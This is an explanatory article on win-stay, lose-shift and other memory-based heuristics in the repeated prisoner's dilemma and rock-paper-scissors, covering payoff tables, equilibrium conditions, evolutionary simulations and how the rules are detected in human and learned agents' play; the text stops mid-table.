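# Win-stay, lose-shift and other sequential heuristics in repeated games: how they are detected and what they reveal about learned agents

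## What is a sequential heuristic in a repeated game?

A sequential heuristic is a simple rule that picks a player's next move in a repeated game from the moves or outcomes of the last few rounds. The best-known example is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), in which a player repeats the last move if it turned out well and changes it if it turned out badly. A player can follow such a rule with almost no memory and without a theory of what the other player is thinking. Psychologists have used these rules since the 1950s to explain how people learn in games, and researchers now look for them in the play of programs that learned to play through training.

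Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can gain by cooperating, and rock-paper-scissors, which in its usual form is purely competitive.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The game dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners and a prosecutor to explain the game to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

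Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. A player who cooperates against a defector gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, and the usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
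|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so in a single round two players who care only about their own payoffs will both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

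Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, so this is not an equilibrium either.

For repeated play, researchers usually also require R to be greater than the average of T and S, which is 2.5 here. Otherwise, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily.

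### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no move is always best. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016), a review of the research, sets the payoffs at 1 for a tie, 0 for a loss and some number above 1 for a win. If a win is worth 2, the two players' payoffs always add up to 2, so one player's payoff can rise only if the other's falls.

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 2 × ½ from wins against rock and 1 × ¼ from ties, or 1.25 on average. Rock earns 1 and scissors 0.75, so paper is the best reply. The other player can exploit any such imbalance. All three replies earn the same amount, 1, only when the opponent plays each move one third of the time. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to do this.

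The one-third figure depends on the payoffs. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used a version in which rock beating scissors has a higher payoff than the other wins, which moves the equilibrium to a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. They wanted to distinguish a player who had found the equilibrium from one choosing uniformly at random, because the two look the same in the standard game.

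To be safe, a player who makes each move a third of the time must also choose each one independently of everything that happened before. As Zhou points out, a rational opponent may detect and exploit any regularity. People find independent choice hard because the human brain is poor at producing random sequences.

### Histories, strategies and rules of thumb

A repeated game is a series of rounds of the same game in which the players remember earlier rounds. The record of past rounds is called the history, and a strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, for every possible history. A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so a player choosing a move in the tenth round faces one of 4⁹ = 262,144 possible histories. In rock-paper-scissors, the number is 9⁹, or about 387 million.

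Repetition also changes what counts as rational in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. If another round is always possible, there is no known last round from which to start this reasoning. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is then in Nash equilibrium with itself if another round is likely enough. So is unconditional defection, and so are many other strategies. Equilibrium theory is therefore little help in predicting which rule a given player will use, so the rule has to be inferred from the record of play.

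A sequential heuristic is a rule for choosing the next move that ignores nearly all of the game's history. Many of the rules in this literature, including tit-for-tat and WSLS, are memory-one strategies, in which the next move depends only on both players' moves in the last round. Others use less information or slightly more. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) lists several rules for rock-paper-scissors. One always plays the move that would lose to the player's own last move, whatever the opponent did. Another uses more of the history, combining the last outcome with how the player had changed its move going into that round. After a loss, a player using this rule does one thing if it had repeated its previous move and another if it had switched.

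### What counts as a win

In the prisoner's dilemma, WSLS means repeating the last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changing it after a payoff of 1 or 0. In rock-paper-scissors, it means repeating the last move after winning a round and playing one of the other two after losing.

Win-stay, lose-shift can produce different behavior depending on which payoffs count as wins. *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1998) makes that choice explicit by giving the player an aspiration level. The player repeats a move if and only if the last payoff was at least that high. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the standard rule needs a level above 1 and no higher than 3. At a level of 4, mutual cooperation counts as a loss, so two cooperators both defect in the next round. At a level of 1, mutual defection counts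 as a win, so two defectors keep defecting.

Ties in rock-paper-scissors pose the same problem. If a win scores 2 and a tie scores 1, a tie is a failure at an aspiration level of 2 and a success at a level of 1. A claim that someone "follows win-stay, lose-shift" in this game is incomplete unless it specifies what the player does after a tie. It also doesn't specify whether the player shifts to the move that beats the old one (an upgrade) or to the move that the old one beats (a downgrade).

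### Equal frequencies, predictable moves

Over ten rounds, a player might play rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, rock. The counts are four, three and three, as even as ten rounds allow, so a test of move frequencies would show no bias. The pattern is in the transitions from one move to the next. Each is an upgrade, a switch to the move that beats the player's previous one. An opponent who notices this cycle can win every round from then on.

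A player can be just as predictable without such an obvious cycle. The player in the next record stays after a win, upgrades after a loss and downgrades after a tie.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Result for player | Player's next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | Win | Stay |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | Loss | Upgrade |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | Loss | Upgrade |
| 4 | Scissors | Scissors | Tie | Downgrade |
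| 5 | Paper | Rock | Win | Stay |
| 6 | Paper | Paper | Tie | Downgrade |
| 7 | Rock | Rock | Tie | Downgrade |
| 8 | Scissors | Paper | Win | Stay |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | Loss | Upgrade |
| 10 | Rock | Scissors | Win | |

The counts are again four, three and three. The transitions are evenly split into three stays, three upgrades and three downgrades. The player's last move does not help predict the next one, since rock is followed once each by rock, paper and scissors, and the same is true of the other two moves. The pattern appears only when the transitions are sorted by the result of the previous round, which determines every one of them.

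Frequency bias is a preference for some moves over others, while sequential dependence is a link between one round and the next. A player can have either without the other, so researchers record transitions between moves as well as counts of each move. They usually split the transitions by whether the player had just won, lost or tied.

### Where the idea came from

The idea behind WSLS is older than game theory. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which he stated in several versions from 1898 on, holds that animals become more likely to repeat a response that brought satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) describes WSLS as essentially a formal version of that law.

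In an early mathematical treatment, *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) considered a single player, a gambler with two coins of unknown bias who earns a dollar for every head. The gambler picks the first coin at random, then keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails. If one coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, a spell with the good coin lasts five tosses on average and a spell with the bad one fewer than two. The gambler therefore spends three quarters of the time on the good coin and gets heads 70 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 60 per cent from picking one coin at random and keeping it.

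Robbins also showed that, in the long run, the switching rule costs at most about 17 cents per toss compared with always using the better coin, while picking a coin at random and keeping it can cost 50 cents. A gambler following the switching rule never settles on the better coin, because the rule uses only the result of the last toss. Robbins described a better rule that uses each coin's average result over all past tosses, and its loss per toss shrinks to zero.

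Psychologists came to the rule through a 1956 experiment in which Joseph Sidowski and colleagues put pairs of students in separate booths, each with two buttons. One button gave the student's partner a point and the other gave the partner an electric shock, but neither student knew that anyone else was involved. The researchers called this the minimal social situation. Over many rounds, the students came to give each other points more often than chance would predict.

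John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed in 1959 that WSLS was the reason. If both students give points, both repeat their choice. If both give shocks, both switch, and from then on both give points. If only one gives a shock, the student who received it switches and the other does not, so both give shocks in the next round and points in the one after. Two people who follow the rule strictly therefore cooperate by the third round, even if neither knows the other exists.

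Real pairs were far slower, with cooperative choices typically reaching about 75 per cent after 200 rounds, according to Colman and colleagues. Kelley, Thibaut and two colleagues examined the choices themselves in 1962. *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation* (Siegel, 1976) reports that their participants gradually came to repeat rewarded choices during the session but showed no tendency to change punished ones.

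Siegel's own study of 19 pairs of schoolchildren fit the theory even less well. Ten pairs learned to cooperate without help, but the children at first followed the rule only about half the time, as they would have by pressing buttons at random, and did not follow it significantly more often later. Siegel concluded that following the rule might not be necessary for cooperation to develop. The pairs' cooperation was poor evidence that they had used WSLS, even though WSLS would also have led them to cooperate.

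Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah described the same rule in their 1965 book on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and called it "Simpleton". The mathematicians David and Vivian Kraines rediscovered it in 1989 and named it Pavlov because it resembles a reflex. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) made it a serious rival to tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy in the field.

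### Agents whose rules nobody wrote

Simpleton and tit-for-tat are rules that somebody wrote down, and anyone can check what they do. But a learned agent's way of playing comes from training.

One kind of learned agent is the reinforcement learner, a program that tries moves, gets a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to make moves that earn higher rewards more likely. Its programmers write the adjustment procedure but not the resulting strategy. Researchers have trained many such players for the prisoner's dilemma by matching them against a large library of published strategies, and some play very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the results "rather opaque". It is hard to work out what one of these players will do at a given moment, though easy enough to count how often it returns cooperation or retaliates.

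The other kind is the language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To have one play, researchers describe the game and the earlier rounds in writing and ask for a move. Zheng and colleagues did this with six models in both games. The training text may well include descriptions of tit-for-tat and WSLS, but no one programmed the models to use either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that language models develop their own strategies during training, which are inscrutable even to their developers.

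Researchers can infer the rule from a record of play for both kinds of agent, as Kelley did with the students. With a trained system, but not with a student, they can also try to read the rule from its internal workings.

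## How does win-stay, lose-shift work in the prisoner's dilemma?

A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways: CC, CD, DC or DD, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and the player's own move comes first. Researchers therefore write a memory-one strategy as four probabilities of cooperating in the next round, one for each outcome.

In this notation WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). An unconditional cooperator plays (1, 1, 1, 1), an unconditional defector plays (0, 0, 0, 0), and someone who tosses a coin every round plays (½, ½, ½, ½). The notation leaves out the first move, which does not affect average payoffs in a very long game with occasional mistakes.

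| Last round (own move first) | Payoff | WSLS player's next move | Tit-for-tat player's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | R = 3 | Cooperate (stay) | Cooperate |
| CD | S = 0 | Defect (shift) | Defect |
| DC | T = 5 | Defect (stay) | Cooperate |
| DD | P = 1 | Cooperate (shift) | Defect |

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) counts the payoffs T and R as wins and P and S as losses. A cooperator gets R if the other player cooperates and S if not, while a defector gets T if the other player cooperates and P if not. A round is therefore a win if the other player cooperated and a loss if they defected. A WSLS player repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss, so it cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the last round.

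The table also shows why the two rules can be hard to tell apart. They prescribe the same move when the player has just cooperated and opposite moves when it has just defected, so the record of a player that never defects fits both rules equally well. Between two cooperative players, only a mistake produces the rounds that would distinguish the rules.

### After a mistake

Suppose that two players are cooperating and that player A defects by accident in round 2.

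| Round | WSLS player A | WSLS player B | Tit-for-tat player A | Tit-for-tat player B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 2 | **Defect (mistake)** | Cooperate | **Defect (mistake)** | Cooperate |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| 5 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

If both players use WSLS and A defects by mistake in round 2, A gets 5 and keeps defecting, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both get 1 in round 3, so both switch again and return to cooperation in round 4. Over rounds 2 and 3, A earns 5 + 1 = 6, the same as it would have earned from two rounds of mutual cooperation, while B earns 1 instead of 6.

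Two tit-for-tat players copy each other's last move, so after one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting. This continues until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long game they spend equal time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points per round. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two players choosing at random would do just as well. The average is the same however rare mistakes are, as long as they sometimes happen and the game is long enough.

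In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) calculated the long-run payoffs for both rules. If each player makes a mistake with a small probability e in each round, two WSLS players average about 3 − 5e points per round. With a 1% error rate, that is about 2.95 points, while two tit-for-tat players average 2.25.

WSLS players can only correct mistakes this way if both players move at the same time. If they instead take turns, and each compares its own last move with the other's latest move, one mistaken defection starts an endless cycle of defect, defect, cooperate. Imhof and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the simultaneous game. Park et al. (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, note that neither tit-for-tat nor WSLS evolves when players alternate. They give vampire bats donating blood and people asking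 for favors as examples of exchanges that are unlikely to be simultaneous.

### Against other players

When a WSLS player meets an unconditional cooperator, both cooperate until one of them makes a mistake. If the WSLS player defects by accident, it gets 5 and keeps defecting. If the cooperator defects by accident, the WSLS player gets 0, shifts to defection, gets 5 in the next round and keeps defecting. Another mistake by either player ends the exploitation. The two therefore cooperate in about half the rounds, and the WSLS player exploits the cooperator in the other half. The WSLS player averages 4 and the cooperator 1.5.

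A WSLS player loses out to an unconditional defector. It cooperates and gets 0, shifts to defection and gets 1, then shifts back to cooperation and gets 0 again. It averages 0.5, half of what it would get by always defecting, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3. A tit-for-tat player loses only the first round to a defector and gets 1 in every later round.

A WSLS player and a tit-for-tat player cooperate until one of them makes a mistake. They can then fall into a three-round cycle in which the WSLS player gets T, P and S in turn, an average of 2 points per round. Later mistakes move them in and out of this cycle, and in the long run both players average 2.25 points per round.

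The next table gives each row player's average payoff per round against each column player. The figures come from Imhof and colleagues' formulas, assuming the standard payoffs and very rare mistakes.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Tit-for-tat | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
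| **WSLS** | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

Exploiting unconditional cooperators helps WSLS sustain cooperation in a population. In a tit-for-tat population, unconditional cooperators do at least as well as the tit-for-tat players, so they can become common, and defectors can then exploit them and take over. In a WSLS population, an unconditional cooperator earns 1.5 while everyone else earns 3, so unconditional cooperators stay rare and defectors have few of them to exploit.

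### When WSLS is an equilibrium

In the last column of the table, an unconditional defector earns 3 against a WSLS player, the same as two WSLS players earn from each other. Whether WSLS is a Nash equilibrium against itself therefore depends on the payoffs and on how much the players care about later rounds.

Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Two WSLS players are cooperating, and one of them considers defecting once and then going back to the rule. That player would get T now, P in the next round and R from then on. By continuing to cooperate, the player would get R throughout. The two plans differ only in the first two rounds, so defecting does not pay if

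R + δR ≥ T + δP,

which rearranges to

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).**

The numerator is what the player gains by defecting, and the denominator is what the player loses in the single round of punishment that follows.

Defecting forever is no better than defecting once, because it brings T, P, T, P and so on, which repeats the same two-round comparison. A player also gains nothing by cooperating in the punishment round, when both should defect, because that brings S instead of P and delays the return to cooperation by a round.

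With the standard payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. If the game has any chance of ending, δ is below 1 and WSLS is not an equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, for example, defecting yields 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 over the two rounds, while cooperating yields 3 + 2.7 = 5.7. The two totals are equal only at δ = 1, when future rounds count fully. If nobody makes mistakes, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium against itself at these payoffs once δ reaches two thirds.

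Lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but relaxes the condition for WSLS to δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = ½. This condition holds whenever another round is more likely than not.

When the condition holds, WSLS has an advantage over tit-for-tat because its players have no reason to abandon the rule, even after a mistake. A tit-for-tat player would often do better to overlook another tit-for-tat player's defection, since responding in kind starts a cycle of retaliation.

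Many biologists use a simpler version of the game in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. In a very long game, the condition for WSLS becomes b ≥ 2c. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) compares all 16 memory-one strategies whose four probabilities are 0 or 1. Only three lead to nearly full cooperation when both players use the same one and rarely make mistakes: unconditional cooperation, WSLS, and (1, 1, 1, 0), under which a player defects only after mutual defection. Of the three, only WSLS is ever an equilibrium.

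### Evolutionary simulations

An equilibrium condition shows whether a population that already uses WSLS can keep it, but not how a population would come to use it. Researchers have mostly studied how that happens with evolutionary models, in which a population of strategies plays the repeated game and those that score well become more common.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund first ran simulations in which a player could react only to the other player's last move. This excluded WSLS, which also depends on the player's own last move. Most of these populations ended in defection. But if one of the initial strategies was very close to tit-for-tat, it eventually drove out the defectors, and then generous tit-for-tat replaced it. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and randomly cooperates after some defections.

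In the 1993 simulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, all four probabilities could vary. Each population began with players who cooperated half the time whatever had happened. Strategies grew or shrank in proportion to their scores, and every 100 generations the researchers introduced a small amount of a new, randomly chosen strategy. No probability could be exactly 0 or 1, so every player occasionally departed from its usual behavior.

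After ten million generations, 90 per cent of the runs had reached steady mutual cooperation. Strategies close to (1, 0, 0, 1) dominated 91.7 per cent of these cooperative runs, while tit-for-tat and its generous version accounted for less than 8.3 per cent. Nowak and Sigmund attribute this to WSLS players' ability to correct mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators.

The economist Bruce Linster got a different result in the early 1990s with 26 simple strategies that never made random errors. No strategy dominated his populations as thoroughly as WSLS had dominated Nowak and Sigmund's. The most successful was usually "grim", or (1, 0, 0, 0), which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. It generally grew to more than half of the population, while WSLS survived in smaller numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that errors explain the difference, since a single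 mistake between two grim players leads to a long run of mutual defection. If so, WSLS owes much of its success to the assumption that players make mistakes.

Simulations can also depend on which random strategies appear. Imhof and colleagues avoided this by calculating the outcome exactly for a population with only four strategies: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat and WSLS. At each step of their model, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. The offspring nearly always has the parent's strategy but occasionally mutates to a different one. They worked out which strategy a very large population would use almost all the time if mutations were very rare.

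The answer depends on which strategies are available:

| Strategies in the population | Strategy that prevails |
|---|---|
| Unconditional defection, tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| The same two, plus unconditional cooperation | Unconditional defection |
| Unconditional defection, WSLS, with or without unconditional cooperation | WSLS if b/c is above 3, otherwise unconditional defection |
| All four | WSLS if b/c is above 2, otherwise unconditional defection |

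The threshold of 3 applies when payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. When the effect is strong and WSLS competes only with unconditional defection, the threshold rises to about 3.6.

Two WSLS players each earn b − c per round, and a defector earns b/2 per round against a WSLS player, so WSLS can resist a few defectors once b is above 2c. Replacing a population of defectors requires a higher b, because each WSLS player loses c/2 per round against a defector. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, WSLS earns more than defection only if b is above 3c.

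Tit-for-tat lowers the threshold because it gets started among defectors more easily than WSLS does. Tit-for-tat players lose almost nothing to defectors and gain from meeting each other, so a few of them can take over. WSLS players can then enter the tit-for-tat population, because they do as well against tit-for-tat players as those players do against each other, and better among themselves. Imhof and colleagues call tit-for-tat a catalyst, since it makes cooperation possible but never prevails when all four strategies are present.

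They also calculated results for a population of 10,000, with c = 1. The population used WSLS 96.5 per cent of the time at b = 2.5, but used unconditional defection 92 per cent of the time at b = 2. When they added a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, it prevailed 67 per cent of the time at b = 2, and WSLS only 2 per cent. At b = 2.5, WSLS still prevailed 94 per cent of the time.

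WSLS therefore beats tit-for-tat in these models when players move simultaneously, sometimes make mistakes and gain enough from cooperation. For payoffs that do not fit the cost-and-benefit version, Imhof and colleagues show that WSLS prevails among the four strategies if 2R is greater than T + P and P is less than the average of the four payoffs. The standard values do not meet the first requirement because 2R and T + P are both 6. With T = 4, both requirements hold.

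### Shifting only some of the time

A WSLS player is easy to exploit because it always returns to cooperation after mutual defection. One remedy is the strategy (1, 0, 0, x), which in that case returns to cooperation with probability x and otherwise keeps defecting.

An unconditional defector then meets cooperation in a fraction x/(1 + x) of rounds instead of half of them, and earns (xT + P)/(1 + x) on average. This is less than R whenever

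x < (R − P)/(T − R).

With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 1, so any x below 1 breaks the tie. At x = 0.9, the defector averages 2.89 instead of 3. If T were 5.5, x would have to be below 0.8.

Hesitation also slows recovery from mistakes. Both players must return to cooperation in the same round, because if only one does, both defect in the next. At x = 0.9, two players take about 1.46 rounds on average to get from mutual defection back to mutual cooperation, while strict WSLS players take one.

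David and Vivian Kraines, who introduced the name Pavlov in 1989, studied a family of rules in which a player's probability of cooperating changes during the game. The player becomes more likely to repeat its last move after a good payoff and less likely to repeat it after a bad one. The probability changes in steps of 1/n, by one step after R or P and two after T or S. The player needs to remember only its current probability and its last payoff. When n = 1, a single step takes the player from certain defection to certain cooperation, and the rule is WSLS.

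The Kraineses thought this simplest case deserved its older name, "Simpleton", and preferred n = 3 or n = 4. Higher values of n do slightly better against players who cooperate at a fixed rate of at least one half, but the time two players using the strategy need to settle into cooperation grows exponentially with n.

Kraines and Kraines (1995), in *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, studied populations made up only of these rules. Only players who learned slightly faster than the rest had an advantage, so faster learning could spread only gradually. Slower learners could not invade, and neither could much faster ones, because they overreacted. WSLS often did poorly for this reason. The players in this study adjusted their probabilities from round to round, while Nowak and Sigmund's had fixed probabilities, which may be why the two studies'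 results seem to conflict.

A Pavlov player with n = 4 can be hard to distinguish from a hesitant WSLS player in a record of play. Its strategy is not memory-one, because its current probability of cooperating reflects many earlier rounds. But an observer who sorts its moves only by the result of the last round will get four cooperation rates, and may mistake them for fixed probabilities.

### Longer memory

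Another way to deter defectors is to punish them for longer. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, started from three properties they thought a stable cooperative strategy should have. Its users should keep cooperating with each other once they have begun, return to cooperation within a limited time after a mistake, and punish anyone who defects against them. Among memory-one strategies, only WSLS has all three properties.

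For players who remember more rounds, the same properties lead to what Hilbe and colleagues call all-or-none strategies. A player using one cooperates only if all the players made the same move as one another in each of the last k rounds. With k = 1, this is WSLS. With k = 2, one mistaken defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection before both players cooperate again.

In a very long game, an all-or-none strategy is an equilibrium if

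k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

A defector gains T − R once and then loses R − P in each of k rounds of punishment, so a longer punishment can outweigh a larger temptation. With the standard payoffs, defection breaks even when k = 1 but loses when k = 2, because the defector gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds instead of 9. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, two rounds of punishment deter defection once δ is above about 0.62. In the cost-and-benefit version, b/c has to be at least 2 for k = 1 but only 1.5 for k = 2.

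Hilbe and colleagues then looked for other stable ways to cooperate. A player who remembers two rounds can face 16 different histories, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic strategies. They tested all of them with a mistake rate of 1 per cent and found 11 that were cooperative and in equilibrium with themselves at typical payoffs. Four were equivalent to the all-or-none strategy with k = 2, and four to WSLS. The other three were versions of WSLS in which the punishment comes one round late.

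Two strategies are "equivalent" here if they differ only after histories that almost never occur. Two players can therefore follow different rules and still make practically the same moves against any opponent. Hilbe and colleagues note that such strategies become harder to tell apart as mistakes become rarer.

In their evolutionary simulations, populations of 100 players began with unconditional defection. Cooperation rose sharply once the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, passed 1.5 if players remembered two rounds, but became substantial only above 2 if they remembered one. At b/c = 3, players with two-round memory could have used WSLS, but the strategies that lasted longest looked more like the all-or-none strategy with k = 2 than like WSLS.

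Longer memory may still not spread. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) let players with different memory capacities compete. Players who could choose from more complex strategies often lost to those with simpler ones. Everyone would have done best if all had used the more complex strategies, so choosing how much to remember was itself a social dilemma.

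### Choosing a strategy by watching others

Evolutionary models usually assume that a newcomer can copy a successful strategy exactly, as if by inheritance. But someone who learns by watching sees only moves and has to guess the rule behind them. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) asked whether WSLS could survive when players learn this way in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

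In one model, the benefit of cooperation is 1, its cost is c, and players choose among the 16 memory-one strategies that involve no random choice. In the first version, a newcomer knows which strategy everyone else uses and picks the best reply to it. Three strategies are then best replies to themselves: unconditional defection at any cost, grim if c is above ⅓, and WSLS if c is at most ½. Only WSLS leads to cooperation. The best reply to tit-for-tat is unconditional cooperation, because it avoids the cycles of retaliation that follow mistakes. The best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect, so a tit-for-tat population would shift first to unconditional cooperation and then to defection.

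Next, they supposed that the newcomer watches other pairs for a while before joining in, but not long enough to see a mistake. If everyone cooperates, the rule could be WSLS, unconditional cooperation or (1, 1, 1, 0). If everyone defects, it could be unconditional defection, grim or (0, 1, 1, 0), which is the exact opposite of WSLS. The newcomer considers the three candidates equally likely and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff.

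A newcomer who sees only cooperation will choose WSLS if c is below 2/9, meaning the benefit is more than 4.5 times the cost. WSLS is then a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given that player's beliefs and nothing the player observes contradicts them, although they may be wrong about situations that never come up. At higher costs, the newcomer does better by betting that the others are exploitable and playing (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection. WSLS is still a Nash equilibrium for c between 2/9 and ½, but players who learned only by watching would not sustain it.

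A newcomer who sees only defection will also choose WSLS if c is below 16/33, just under one half. Unconditional defection is therefore not self-confirming for these values of c, even though it is always a Nash equilibrium. Kim and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about other people's strategies can help a population escape defection.

That conclusion depends heavily on the newcomer treating (0, 1, 1, 0) as a real possibility. WSLS is the best reply to this strategy and earns nearly the full benefit of 1 per round against it. If the newcomer considered only unconditional defection and grim, and thought them equally likely, Kim and colleagues' formulas would favor WSLS only for costs between about 0.15 and 0.18. It is not obvious why a newcomer surrounded by defectors would give a one-in-three chance to a rule that no one has been observed following.

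The uncertainty disappears if the newcomer watches for long enough. If players make a mistake once in a thousand moves, a hundred observations will usually contain none, and the three cooperative rules will look identical. Many thousands of observations will include enough mistakes to show how players respond to them, so the newcomer can choose as well as someone who knew the rule from the start.

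## What do stay, upgrade and downgrade describe?

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shifts after losing with rock can play either paper or scissors, and the term "lose-shift" doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers therefore divide shifts into upgrades, where the player switches to the move that beats their last one (rock to paper), and downgrades, where the player switches to the move their last one beats (rock to scissors). Repeating the last move is a stay.

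Numbering the moves lets us treat these steps as arithmetic modulo 3, in which the count returns to 0 after 2. If rock is 0, paper is 1 and scissors is 2, each move beats the one before it. An upgrade therefore adds 1 to the player's last move, a downgrade subtracts 1 and a stay adds 0. Two upgrades in a row take a player from rock to paper to scissors, and a single downgrade from rock also leads to scissors.

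### Nine probabilities

A player may take different steps after a win, a tie and a loss. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) described a player by nine probabilities, one for each step after each result. The three probabilities for each result must add up to 1, so only six of the nine can vary freely. The next table shows a set of these probabilities that they found in a computer search for profitable rules.

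| Last result | Stay (+0) | Upgrade (+1) | Downgrade (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Tie | 0.146 | 0.791 | 0.063 |
| Loss | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

This player nearly always stays after a win and downgrades after a loss, and usually upgrades after a tie.

In general, describing a memory-one strategy takes 18 numbers, two free probabilities for each of the nine ways a round can end. The table uses only six because it treats a win with rock the same as a win with paper or scissors, and does likewise for ties and losses.

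Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) fixes only part of the table, as do three related rules.

| Rule | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Stay | Upgrade or downgrade |
| Win-shift, lose-stay | Upgrade or downgrade | Stay |
| Win-stay, lose-upgrade | Stay | Upgrade |
| Win-downgrade, lose-stay | Downgrade | Stay |

Win-stay, lose-upgrade is one form of WSLS, and win-downgrade, lose-stay is one form of its reverse. In *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021) programmed opponents that usually followed these two rules. None of the names of these strategies covers ties.

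Abandoning a successful choice can make sense outside this game. Nectar-feeding birds, for example, do well to leave a flower they have just emptied (Dyson, 2019, *Behavioural Isomorphism, Cognitive Economy and Recursive Thought in Non-Transitive Game Strategy*).

A player who stays after wins and upgrades after losses plays the move that won the last round, no matter who played it. For example, a player who loses with rock has lost to paper, and upgrading from rock leads to paper. A player who downgrades after wins and stays after losses plays the move that lost the last round.

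### One behavior, several descriptions

Anyone who knows a player's last move and the result can work out the opponent's last move, since a player who lost with rock must have faced paper. Every rule based on results can therefore be restated in terms of both players' last moves, and a few depend only on the opponent's last move.

A player who stays after a win, upgrades after a tie and downgrades after a loss always plays the move that beats the opponent's last move. After a win, the player's last move already beats the opponent's, so the player repeats it. After a tie, both have played the same move, so upgrading beats the opponent's move as well as the player's own. After a loss with rock against paper, downgrading leads to scissors, which beats paper. The table shows all nine cases.

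| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Result | Best reply to opponent's last move | Step from player's last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Scissors | Win | Rock | Stay |
| Paper | Rock | Win | Paper | Stay |
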